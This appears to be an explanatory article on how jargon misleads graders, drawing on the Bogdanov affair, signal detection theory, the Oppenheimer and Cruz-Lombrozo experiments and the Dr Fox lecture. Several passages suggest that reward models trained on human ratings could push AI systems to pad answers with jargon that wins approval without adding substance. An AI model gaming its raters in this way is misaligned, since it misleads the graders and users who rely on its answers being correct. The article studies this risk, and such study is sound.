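# How evaluators mistake fluent technical vocabulary for expertise, and how to grade AI answers despite it

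## Expertise, its outward signs and the errors of graders

People often have to judge answers that they cannot check. An examiner may sit on the committee for a thesis outside her specialty, or a contractor may score a chatbot's answers to chemistry questions when he last studied chemistry at school. Graders (anyone who scores or ranks answers from people or AI models) in this position rely on outward signs, such as how confident an answer sounds, how long it is and who wrote it. Technical vocabulary is one of the most visible signs. It is often reliable, because people who learn a subject also learn its terms. But people can learn the terms without understanding the subject, and a grader who relies on vocabulary will then accept answers that are wrong or empty. This error matters for AI because developers train and test their models partly on human ratings, and those models use the vocabulary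 of almost any field whether or not their answers are right.

The Bogdanov affair of 2002 is a well-documented case among professional physicists. Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, French twins known for presenting science programmes on television, had obtained doctorates and published journal articles on the universe at its very beginning. That October a rumour spread that the work was a hoax, which the brothers denied, and physicists began to read it closely. Roman Jackiw of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had read and approved Igor's thesis. Overbye (2002), in *French Physicists' Cosmic Theory Creates a Big Bang of Its Own*, reported that Jackiw found it speculative but "intriguing". Jackiw did not understand many points in the thesis, and in its defence he cited "some originality and some familiarity with the jargon". Frank Wilczek, who edited a journal that had published one of the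 articles, said that the paper had "a lot of the right buzz words". Distler (2002), in *Half Full or Half Empty?*, quoted Wilczek's remark from the same newspaper story.

John Baez, a quantum gravity theorist at the University of California, Riverside, tried to work out what the sentences meant. One article stated that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings always lines up with the initial singularity, the origin of physical space. Baez repeatedly restated the claim in plainer terms until he arrived at "any plane contains a point", which is true but explains nothing about inertia, the article's subject. One of Grichka's examiners, Ignatios Antoniadis, later withdrew the favourable opinion he had given after a quick reading, and said that the scientific language "was just an appearance". Jackiw may have set a low bar for a speculative thesis, and one case cannot show how often examiners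 err. Still, familiarity with the jargon would be grounds for approving any text with the right words in it, whatever its sentences claimed.

### Expertise, cues and cue validity

Expertise is the ability to answer a field's questions correctly and do its tasks well, not just to sound able to. Judges can't see expertise directly, so they infer it from cues, which are visible features such as vocabulary or length. The usual framework for such inferences is the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) uses weather forecasting as one of its examples. A forecaster can't observe tomorrow's temperature and works from today's readings, much as one looks at an object through a lens.

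In the model, each cue has some real association with the quality being judged, and the strength of that association is its cue validity (Brunswik called it ecological validity). Each cue also has some influence on the judge's verdict, which psychologists call cue utilisation. Accuracy is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth.

Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the model with Kenneth Hammond's 1955 study, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, so a typical clinician's estimates accounted for only about 22% of the variation in scores (0.47 squared). The estimates may have fallen short because the inkblot features have little to do with IQ, in which case no clinician could do much better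 with them. The clinicians may also have given the features the wrong weights, or weighed the same feature differently from one patient to the next.

Graders of technical answers can't see correctness directly, and jargon is one of the cues they use to judge it. Jargon means words that specialists use and most other people don't know. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) defines it similarly and adds that speakers often use it to demonstrate expertise. That habit gives the cue some validity, but it also gives people a motive to fake it. An answer full of technical terms may come from long training or from imitation, and the terms look the same either way.

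Graders therefore err when they let jargon influence a verdict more than its validity justifies in the set of answers being graded. A grader who gives jargon some weight where it has some validity is not using a faulty method, even though some verdicts will be wrong. Because jargon's validity depends on the set of answers, the same habit can serve a grader well with one group of writers and badly with another.

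### Three senses of "fluency"

Discussions of this error often reach for the word "fluency", and it covers at least three different things.

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read. A text may be hard to read because its argument is muddled, the print is poor or the reader is tired. Readers notice how easy or hard a text feels more readily than they notice why, so a bad typeface can count against a good argument. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists the questions people ask of a claim, including whether it fits what they already know, whether evidence supports it and whether its source is credible. A reader can answer each question by examining the details or, with less effort, by relying on how easy the claim is to read. For every question, ease makes the reader more likely to accept the claim.

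Verbal fluency is how smoothly and idiomatically a speaker or writer uses a field's language. It is a feature of the performance, and a reader can recognise it without finding the text easy at all. A layman listening to two surgeons may follow almost nothing and still be sure that both are at home in the vocabulary. (Neuropsychologists also use the term for a test that asks people to name as many words as they can in a minute, which is a separate matter.)

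The fluency heuristic comes from research on decisions and is much narrower. Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig gave it a precise form in 2005, in a computer model of memory, and Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, tested it on people. It is a rule for choosing between two things that the judge recognises: if one comes to mind faster, infer that it has the higher value on whatever is in question. Asked which of two cities is larger, a person who uses the rule picks the name that he recognised sooner. The rule can work because the world leaves traces in memory. Newspapers tend to write more about strong tennis players than about weak ones, people retrieve names faster when they have met them often, and so speed of retrieval carries some information about strength. Hertwig and colleagues measure how much with a simple ratio,

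v = R / (R + W),

where R is the number of pairs in which the faster-recognised item really does have the higher value and W the number in which it has the lower. A value of 0.5 is chance. To find out whether the rule is worth using, they timed 160 students in Basel as they recognised the names of American cities, German companies, musicians, athletes and billionaires, and they concluded that speed of retrieval can stand in for real quantities. They also warn that it can be high for the wrong reasons, for instance because the name came up yesterday.

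Schooler and Hertwig took the term "fluency heuristic" from older work on memory by Larry Jacoby and others, who had studied how people attribute easy processing of an item to past experience, feel it as familiarity and conclude that they have met the item before. The heuristic closely resembles the availability heuristic of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A person using availability judges the risk of heart attack by how easily cases among his acquaintances come to mind, while a person using fluency judges it by how fast he recognises the words "heart attack". Hertwig and colleagues concede that the two heuristics are the same if availability is defined broadly enough.

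The fluency heuristic mostly doesn't describe a grader reading a technical answer, because she is judging a text rather than comparing how quickly two names come to mind. It might apply in the rare case where she prefers the answer that mentions a method whose name she recognises at once, but "fluency heuristic" is the wrong name for the error as a whole.

Jargon usually makes a text harder to read, which is a problem for the seemingly better explanation that people trust what they can process easily. Bullock and colleagues gave 650 American adults short paragraphs on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some participants read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and others read versions of the same length with simpler wording. On a seven-point scale of ease, the jargon versions scored 4.57 and the plain ones 5.27. Offering definitions, which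 appeared when the reader moved the mouse over a term, made no detectable difference. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports the same disruption with the same number of participants, so the two papers probably describe one experiment and should count once. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but part of the gap is built into the measure, since the scale includes the item "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me" and jargon consists of unfamiliar terms.

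Jargon therefore tends to lower processing fluency while displaying verbal fluency. If readers simply trusted whatever was easy to read, technical vocabulary would always make a writer seem less credible, and graders would not mistake it for expertise. Most likely, readers also infer that "people who talk like this usually know", and in some settings this inference outweighs the annoyance of hard reading. Experiments can test which effect is stronger. *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) describes nine experiments in which jargon had different effects on how readers perceived explanations and on how they understood them.

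Processing fluency depends on the reader as well as the text. A grader who has seen "mesa-optimiser" or "eigenvalue" fifty times without learning what it means may still read the word easily, so jargon could raise both kinds of fluency for that grader. Members of the public reading about bioprinting for the first time are therefore a poor guide to how people who grade technical answers every week respond to jargon.

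### Errors that look the same from outside

A grader can overrate a wrong answer in technical language for reasons that have little to do with its vocabulary. One is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises ratings of others. For example, a grader may mark an answer up for accuracy because it is courteous and well laid out. Another is deference to credentials, which depends on facts about the author and would persist if the text were completely reworded. Such deference played some part in the Bogdanov affair. After Igor failed his first defence, his advisers agreed to let him have the doctorate if he published three peer-reviewed articles, so the approval of journal referees stood in for a judgement of the thesis. Graders may also prefer longer answers. Padding an answer with technical terms makes it longer, and a grader who rewards it may be responding to its length.

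Experimenters can separate these cues by changing one at a time. If they replace the technical terms with plain equivalents and keep the author, length, layout and claims the same, any change in the verdict comes from the vocabulary. Bullock and colleagues held the word count constant for this reason. In ordinary grading the cues appear together, so it is seldom possible to tell from past scores which of them influenced the grader. One cue can also affect how the grader judges the others. A technical term may persuade the grader that the writer is learned, and that impression may then raise the marks for clarity and thoroughness through a halo effect.

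### Leniency and discrimination

A grader who accepts more wrong answers when they are written in jargon may have become more lenient, accepting more answers whether right or wrong, or worse at discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones regardless of leniency. Distler made a similar distinction about the physicists in the Bogdanov affair who could not tell whether the papers made sense. They fell into two schools that were equally poor at discrimination and differed only in leniency, since one assumed that a paper they did not understand made sense and the other assumed it was nonsense.

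Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, provides a measure of both. In an invented example, a grader sees 100 answers in plain words, 50 right and 50 wrong, and accepts 45 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Later, when the same answers are rewritten in jargon, the grader accepts 47 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones.

| Invented example | Plain words | Jargon |
|---|---|---|
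| Right answers accepted, of 50 | 45 | 47 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 50 | 15 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.38 | −0.90 |

The hit rate is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. To get from these to discrimination, the theory assumes that each answer leaves the grader with an impression of correctness, stronger or weaker, and that the grader accepts every answer whose impression passes some threshold. Impressions of right answers and of wrong answers each form a bell curve of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d-prime:

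d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the plain answers, d′ = 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8. For the jargon answers, d′ = 1.55 − 0.25, or about 1.3. The two curves are closer together for the jargon answers, so the grader finds it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

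Leniency shows in where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)].

Zero is neutral, and negative values mean a lean towards acceptance. This grader starts out somewhat lenient, at −0.38. Jargon makes the grader more lenient, at −0.90, and less able to tell good answers from bad ones.

Leniency alone would have caused fewer mistakes. A grader who kept a d-prime of 1.8 and relaxed just enough to accept 47 right answers would have accepted about 20 wrong ones, but the actual figure is 30. By this calculation, 5 of the 15 extra mistakes come from leniency and 10 from a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A supervisor can correct leniency by telling the grader to be stricter or by raising the pass mark, but moving the threshold doesn't restore that ability.

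The hit rate also rose. A supervisor who tested the grader only on answers known to be right would therefore conclude that jargon had helped, even though overall accuracy had dropped from 80 to 67 per cent. If these were real counts and the two sets were treated as independent, the fall of 0.5 in d-prime would have a standard error of about 0.45, too large to rule out chance. The doubling of the false positive rate would be clearer, at about three times its standard error. A test with only 50 answers of each kind can thus show that a grader is passing too many wrong answers, but leave it uncertain whether the grader has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

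### Ratings of AI answers

People who grade AI answers mostly either score each answer by itself, say from 1 to 7 or simply as right or wrong, or choose the better of two answers to the same question. Leniency distorts single scores directly. It doesn't affect a choice between two answers in the same style, since the grader has to reject one of them anyway, but lost discrimination still does. By the same theory, the invented grader would pick the right answer over the wrong one about 90 per cent of the time when both are in plain words and about 82 per cent when both are in jargon. The worst case is a right answer in plain words against a wrong one in jargon, where the figure falls to about 77 per cent if the jargon strengthens the grader's impressions and leaves the threshold unchanged. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answer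 people would prefer. The reward model gives every answer a score, and training adjusts it so that answers graders chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. The developers then train the AI model to produce answers that score highly, or use the scores to pick the best of several drafts. Nothing in this procedure separates a preference for correct answers from a preference for answers that sound expert. If graders of AI answers do overrate technical vocabulary, which is a matter for evidence, the reward model will learn to predict that preference too, and the AI model will get higher scores for technical vocabulary even where it adds nothing to the answer.

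## How technical terms change readers' judgement of an explanation

Many students believe that difficult words make a writer look clever. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates about their essays, and 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two-thirds had used a thesaurus to do it. The belief is plausible because people with large vocabularies tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and readers who assume that authors write as simply as they can may take a hard text as a sign of hard ideas. But readers may also hold it against the author that a hard text is tiresome to read.

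Psychologists who study explanations have often found that technical terms make an explanation more satisfying, while researchers in science communication have found that such terms confuse readers and put them off. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo argue that these findings conflict because the two groups used different kinds of text and asked readers different questions. This is the best current explanation of the conflict, though some parts of it have less evidence behind them than others.

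### Long words in place of short ones

In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 undergraduates each read an excerpt from one of six personal statements for graduate study in English. Some read the original, and others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with the longest suitable entry in Microsoft Word 2000's thesaurus. "I want to explore the shape and the meaning of the novel" became "I want to investigate the character and the connotation of the narrative". The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain acceptance). The originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered versions −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1. Longer words didn't detectably help either weak or strong essays.

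Mechanical substitution also produces bad prose, and the students may have given lower ratings because words were misused. Oppenheimer's second experiment therefore used two published translations of the same paragraph of Descartes, one harder to read than the other. Thirty-nine students each read one translation and rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. Half of them knew the author was Descartes.

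| Mean rating of the author's intelligence | Simpler translation | Harder translation |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The simpler translation scored higher under both labels, by about 0.8 points on average. Descartes' name raised scores by about 1.7 points, so these readers gave roughly twice as much weight to who wrote the text as to how it read. However, the experiment is a poor test of vocabulary, because the harder translation is difficult due to its word order. Most of its words are short, but it begins "There remain to be investigated by me many things".

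The third experiment is a better answer to the objection about bad prose. Oppenheimer compared 25 abstracts of sociology dissertations, took the one with the highest proportion of words of nine letters or more, and replaced those words with shorter ones, so that "institutional development" became "societal advance". The 85 students rated the author of the simplified version as more intelligent, at 4.80 against 4.26 for the original, even though any harm from mechanical substitution would have lowered the simplified version's score. This is also the closest of the five experiments to a test of jargon, because some of the long words were sociologists' terms, but it used only one abstract.

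Oppenheimer attributes these results to processing fluency: long words make a text harder to read, and readers blame the author for the difficulty. If so, long words should matter little among readers who found the text equally hard. A mediation analysis tests this by measuring how much of the effect remains when perceived difficulty is held constant. In the first experiment, the correlation between complexity and acceptance shrank from −0.24 to −0.14, and a formal test supported the explanation. The corresponding change was from −0.30 to −0.24 for the Descartes translations and only from −0.21 to −0.20 for the sociology abstract, and neither passed the test. Reading difficulty therefore explains at best some of the effect, and hardly any of it in the sociology experiment.

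Two further experiments changed how easy the page was to read without changing the words. When 51 students read an admission essay in either Times New Roman or an italic decorative font, the decorative font lowered the writer's rating from 4.50 to 4.04. In the other experiment, Oppenheimer printed an essay on a machine that was low on toner. The 27 students rated the writer of the faint, streaky copy as more intelligent than the writer of the clean one (5.0 against 4.0) and were readier to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer's explanation is that they could see why the page was hard to read and overcorrected for it. If he is right, difficulty can lower or raise a rating depending on how obvious its cause is, and he acknowledges that nobody has settled how obvious it must be.

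The statistics are also weaker than they look. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for the comparison of the three essay versions in the first experiment, but the test statistic it gives (an F of 2.46) corresponds to about 0.09. Ordinary two-sided tests give p-values of about 0.06 for the translations, about 0.10 for the font and almost exactly 0.05 for the sociology abstract. Four results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, unless unsuccessful attempts went unpublished, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

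Oppenheimer limits his conclusion to long words used needlessly. Sometimes a long word is the most precise one. Specialists may also read their own jargon easily, and may see a writer who doesn't use it as an outsider.

A later experiment with scientific texts supports him only in part. Markowitz (2024), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, gave 274 American adults short summaries of research papers. The papers' own authors wrote some of the summaries, and the language model GPT-4 wrote simpler ones of the same papers. Markowitz told participants that they didn't need to know the topic and should judge by how the summary was written. They rated the writers of the simpler summaries as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent. The two sets of summaries came from different writers and probably differed in more than vocabulary, so the experiment can't show that vocabulary caused the difference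 in ratings. It does show that readers don't form a single judgement of how good a writer seems, since the same prose can make a writer seem more intelligent but less trustworthy.

Readers also interpret difficulty differently depending on what they think a text is for. Galak and Nelson, in *The virtues of opaque prose*, made passages harder to process by changing the font or manipulating readers' facial expressions. Across three studies, people judged the harder passages to be higher in quality when they thought the source wanted to inform them than when they thought it wanted to entertain them. Someone reading an answer about reactor chemistry presumably expects it to be difficult, so the difficulty may improve their judgement of the answer, or at least not worsen it.

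### Jargon that puts readers off

Genuine jargon had clearer drawbacks in the experiment by Bullock and colleagues on self-driving cars, surgical robots and bioprinting. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) confirms that the same 650 people took part in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, whose lead author was Hillary Shulman. One sentence about surgical robots credited their performance to "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction" in the jargon version and to "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky" in the plain version.

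Participants who read the jargon versions found them harder to read and said they were less interested in science, less well informed about it and less qualified to discuss it. Offering definitions did not help. Shulman thinks readers take specialised words as a sign that they don't belong, and that a definition doesn't change this. Consistent with that view, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* traces the loss of interest to weaker identification with the science community. Definitions may also have failed to help because some readers never looked at them.

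Bullock and colleagues also measured the same readers' resistance to the text, using eight statements including "The scientific messages were not very credible". They estimate that jargon, by making the text harder to read, raised resistance by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. In their model, this resistance in turn raised the perceived risk of the technologies by 0.11 points and lowered support for them by 0.08. They call the effects on risk and support large because the whole model accounts for about a fifth of the variation in answers. But that figure includes differences among people who read the same version, and the estimated effects of jargon are small.

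The paragraphs in this study were reasonably informative in both versions, and the researchers asked mainly about ease, interest and persuasion. A grader has to judge how good an answer is, and the answer often contains very little information. So although these experiments alone would suggest that jargon is a poor way to impress people, that may not hold for grading.

### Circular, minimal and complete explanations

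Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that studies favourable to jargon differed from unfavourable ones in three ways. The favourable studies tended to use poor explanations, add jargon to the text and ask how satisfying the result was. The unfavourable ones tended to use fuller explanations, replace plain words with jargon and ask how comprehensible the result was. Any of these differences might have produced the conflict, so Cruz and Lombrozo varied all three. They first reported the results in *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* (2024), then as part of a series of nine experiments with 6,698 participants in all. Rogers and Shulman commented on that series.

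Their materials included the fact that hard candy gives off flashes of light when crushed. A circular explanation restates the fact without giving a cause. The one for candy read, "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A complete explanation gives the steps between cause and effect. For candy, crushing the sugar produces static electricity, which leads to discharges of energy, and the candy absorbs some of that energy and releases it as visible light. A minimal explanation gives only part of the mechanism. The one for how scented candles might cause bladder cancer, for example, referred to "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" without saying what they were.

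Each explanation came in a plain version, an added-jargon version and a replacement version. The added-jargon version left the plain text mostly unchanged but inserted technical phrases, so that the candy was crushed "and charged leptons collide", releasing light "in the form of electromagnetic waves". The replacement version swapped plain phrases for technical ones without changing the length: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". (Electrons are charged leptons, and visible light is an electromagnetic wave.) The replacement version matters because the added jargon made texts longer, and readers might have been rewarding length.

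Study 1A tested the circular explanations on 737 people, Study 1B the minimal ones on 734, and Study 1C the complete ones on 733. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each read about three phenomena, one in each wording, and rated each explanation from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated rating of the plain wording and how much jargon changed it.

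| | Circular (1A) | Minimal (1B) | Complete (1C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction**, plain wording | 2.81 | 3.91 | 4.40 |
| Change with jargon added | +0.68 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Change with jargon substituted | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| **Comprehensibility**, plain wording | 4.25 | 4.82 | 5.23 |
| Change with jargon added | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Change with jargon substituted | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

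Jargon made an explanation more satisfying only when the explanation was circular. It did so whether it was added to the plain words or replaced them, so extra length can't be the whole reason. In minimal and complete explanations, added jargon made no detectable difference to satisfaction, and substituted jargon lowered it. Readers found the text harder to understand in every case, although the 0.10 drop in comprehensibility when jargon was added to circular explanations is too small to distinguish from chance.

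These results also help explain the earlier ones. Bullock and colleagues replaced plain words with jargon in fairly full paragraphs and asked how easy they were to read. Those conditions are close to the ones in which Cruz and Lombrozo found the largest losses. Oppenheimer's applicants were explaining why they wanted to study literature, so their essays had no missing mechanism for a long word to supply.

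Jargon seems to have roughly halved the gap between readers' ratings of complete and circular explanations, which is the result that matters most for graders. In plain words, complete explanations scored 1.59 points higher than circular ones. The gap was 0.83 points (4.32 against 3.49) when jargon was added to both, and 0.80 when it was substituted in both. Relative to the spread of ratings, the gap fell from about 0.9 standard deviations to about 0.5. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate groups of people. If graders respond in the same way, jargon makes them worse at telling complete explanations from circular ones, as well as more lenient.

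Even with added jargon, a circular explanation averaged 3.49, below the plain minimal explanation at 3.91 and well below the plain complete one at 4.40. These readers noticed that something was wrong with the circular explanation, and the jargon only partly reduced their dissatisfaction.

### The gap-filling account

Cruz and Lombrozo attribute the pattern to readers' assumption that an unfamiliar term fills a gap in the explanation. Suppose a reader asks why scented candles cause bladder cancer and reads that they change how bladder cells replicate. The reader can tell that a step is missing, since the answer doesn't explain how a candle could affect a cell. If the writer adds that the change is in "base excision repair", the reader doesn't know what that is but assumes that it is a real process, that the writer mentioned it for a reason and that it provides the missing step. The explanation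 then seems more complete, and the reader is more satisfied without understanding it any better. A complete explanation has no obvious gap for a term to fill, so jargon only makes it harder to follow.

If this is right, jargon should reduce the gaps that readers perceive, mainly in circular explanations. Study 2A tested this prediction on 1,014 people, half of whom read circular explanations and half complete ones. It covered five phenomena, two of them new (emissions from food waste in landfills and the effect of urban areas on climate). Participants rated how far each explanation had gaps, meaning missing information that a complete explanation would need. Added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and barely changed satisfaction with complete ones (−0.04). It also reduced perceived gaps, and more so in the circular explanations. In the mediation analysis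 for circular explanations, the reduction in perceived gaps accounted for 0.48 points of the gain in satisfaction, while 0.37 points were not explained by it.

Readers might have learned something from the technical terms. A biologist who reads "base excision repair" instead of "repair" learns which process in the cell has gone wrong. The jargon version of a circular explanation is therefore somewhat less empty than the plain one, and a reader who prefers it isn't simply making a mistake.

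Cruz and Lombrozo dealt with this by inventing words. For Study 2B, with 509 participants, they rearranged the letters of the real terms, so that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" in the explanation about food waste became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". Readers could learn no chemistry from these words, but they still found circular explanations more satisfying and less full of gaps with them than without them. Study 2C showed 1,012 people mock social media posts containing invented terms. It dropped the earlier studies' question about how much jargon the text contained, in case the question had drawn attention to the jargon. The invented words again raised satisfaction.

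Invented words had a smaller effect than real ones. In the mediation analyses, the total gain was about 0.85 points with real jargon in Study 2A, 0.42 with rearranged terms in Study 2B and 0.29 in the posts of Study 2C. Some of the decline may have other causes, because the experiments used separate groups and the posts differed from the earlier texts in several ways. Even so, about half of the gain in Study 2A may have come from something that nonsense words lack, such as a fragment of meaning or a familiar sound, while the other half did not require the words to mean anything.

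The mediation results are less decisive than they appear. In Studies 2B and 2C, perceived gaps fully mediated the gain in satisfaction, as the account predicts. But the same people rated gaps and satisfaction at nearly the same moment, and the two questions are close in meaning. Someone who likes an explanation for any reason will probably report fewer gaps in it, so these ratings can't establish which came first. Later experiments in the series tested the account more strongly by making readers confront what an explanation had left out, and satisfaction with circular jargon then fell.

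### Jargon as a sign of an expert source

A simpler explanation is that jargon makes the writer seem like an expert, and readers are more satisfied with whatever an expert tells them. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this in Study 2A by asking how much expertise the source of each explanation had. Jargon raised perceived expertise for both circular and complete explanations, though less for complete ones. If readers were satisfied because the writer seemed expert, jargon should have made complete explanations more satisfying too, but it didn't.

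A defender of the simpler view could answer that jargon raises satisfaction by making the writer look expert, but also lowers it by making the text harder to understand. The two effects might cancel out in a complete explanation, whereas readers of a circular one would have less understanding to lose. Much of the table fits this account, since satisfaction held up best where comprehensibility fell least.

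One comparison counts against apparent expertise as the cause. Substituting jargon in a circular explanation lowered comprehensibility by 0.48 points, and adding jargon to a complete one lowered it by 0.55. Despite these similar drops, satisfaction rose by 0.40 in the circular case and fell by 0.08 in the complete one. Apparent expertise could explain this difference only if jargon raised it much more in circular explanations. Jargon did raise it more there, so this possibility can't be ruled out. Most likely, jargon raises satisfaction mainly by seeming to fill gaps, and making the writer sound expert contributes something. In Study 2A, 0.37 points of the effect did not go through perceived gaps, and apparent expertise could account for some of that.

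Jargon doesn't always make a writer seem more expert. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon. Earlier research had suggested that authors who avoid jargon seem less expert, and that their readers become overconfident in their own judgement. Fick and colleagues found neither effect, but avoiding jargon did make the author seem more honest and better-intentioned. Oppenheimer's students thought less of authors who used long words, whereas Markowitz's participants thought harder summaries had more intelligent authors. These four sets of experiments differ in their texts, their readers and whether they asked about intelligence or expertise, and no one has worked out which difference matters. The evidence on how jargon affects a writer's standing is far less settled than the evidence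 on how it affects readers' judgement of an empty explanation.

The wording of a grading question therefore matters. Graders asked to rate how expert an answer sounds could reward jargon even when the answer is complete and the jargon has only made it harder to follow. Asking them to rate how well the answer explains something is riskiest when the explanation has a gap.

### How far the results reach

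All the participants in these experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo were members of the public, who spent a few minutes on each study, usually for 70 cents. They were not rewarded for being right and had no reason to suspect a trick. The explanations concerned three to five scientific phenomena, chosen because readers were unlikely to know about them, and the circular ones were only a sentence long. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that a better-informed or more sceptical group would respond differently, since the effect probably depends on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant. Studies that compare lay and trained readers are needed to test whether training in a subject changes how readers respond.

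The main results also concern how satisfying readers found the explanations, while a grader usually has to decide whether an answer is right. Participants in Study 2A did rate how true each explanation was, but the gap-filling account was based on the satisfaction ratings. More importantly, the explanations differed in how much they explained, not in whether they were correct. A circular explanation of why crushed candy glows explains nothing, but it isn't false. The experiments therefore can't give a false positive rate, and a reader who finds jargon satisfying might still reject a false statement written in the same vocabulary. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon may also make up for other defects, such as weak evidence, but they did not test this.

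They also caution against calling these readers irrational. No one can learn every science, and most people rely on what others know. A reader who meets "base excision repair" may treat it as a placeholder for something that somebody else understands and could be asked about. The term also suggests that the phenomenon has an underlying cause and a body of research behind it, which is often true and worth knowing. In line with this, jargon made participants in Studies 1A to 1C more inclined to seek an expert's advice before accepting an explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo counted this among the harmful effects of jargon in their 2024 report, while the later article calls it arguably beneficial.

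This defence works well for someone who can ask an expert or has no decision to make. It also relies on writers using technical terms honestly, because readers couldn't tell that the invented words meant nothing. A grader is worse off than an ordinary reader, because if the protocol offers no one to consult, the grader gives a good mark to a term that only stands in for someone else's understanding. Cruz and Lombrozo have a related worry that language models could learn from their training data which features people like in explanations, and add jargon for that reason, whether or not it helps anyone understand.

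## Does training protect an audience from empty technical talk?

The readers in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments were members of the public, who could not tell invented chemistry from real chemistry. Educated professionals might do better. A long education may teach people to notice empty arguments in any subject, or knowledge of a field may let them recognize empty talk only in that field. Anyone recruiting graders needs to know which explanation is right, because people with good degrees are much easier to find than people who know the particular subject.

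### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known evidence that empty talk can impress professionals comes from a 1970 training course for American university teachers in the health professions. The organisers introduced a professional actor as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He spoke for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" and took questions for another half-hour. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had based his script on a popular article about game theory. According to Strømsø (2016) in *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of the research that followed, the rewriting introduced ambiguities, made-up terms, faulty inferences and contradictory claims. The actor added lively gestures, jokes and references to unrelated topics.

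Two more groups of professionals later watched the lecture on film. According to Armstrong (1980), the three audiences totalled 55 highly educated people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and administrators. They rated the lecture favourably, and none of them realised it was nonsense. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) concluded that Fox had seduced his listeners into an illusion of having learned.

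At most, the study shows that advanced training in one subject doesn't guarantee that people will recognize nonsense in another. The audiences were experts in mental health and education, not in game theory. They answered yes or no to questions such as whether Fox seemed interested in his subject, presented it in an interesting way and stimulated their thinking. An attentive listener could truthfully say yes to all three about a good actor. The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how these audiences would have rated a sound lecture from Fox, or the same nonsense read in a monotone. Fox had an impressive introduction, a polished delivery and a technical vocabulary all at once, and any of them could have produced the ratings.

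### Later experiments with the same actor

Ware later ran a series of proper experiments with Reed Williams, and many retellings merge these with the original lecture. For example, Learning Spy's *What Dr Fox teaches us about the importance of subject knowledge* (2016) wrongly describes the 1973 study as having a second group taught by a real scientist. Few people who cite the study seem to have seen the lecture. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, reports that Mikhail Simkin, who studies citation habits, wrote to 70 authors who had cited the study. Of the 48 who replied, five had watched the film of the lecture.

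Ware and Williams tested whether students' ratings reflect how much a lecture contains. In 1975 they filmed the actor giving six versions of a lecture on one medical topic. The versions had three levels of content, measured by how many relevant points he covered, and he gave each level one lively and one flat delivery. When he covered fewer points, he filled the time with anecdotes and irrelevant detail. According to Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, 207 students rated the lectures and took a 26-item test on the material.

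Students who saw the flat lecturer rated the fuller lectures higher. Students who saw the lively lecturer rated him equally well however little he covered, although they learned less from the thinner lectures. The lively lecturer's students also scored higher on the test than the flat lecturer's, so he deserved some of the extra credit he got for liveliness. The result is evidence that a lively delivery can keep raters from noticing missing material. But the thin lectures were padded, not meaningless, and the experiment varied delivery and content rather than vocabulary, so it has no direct bearing on jargon.

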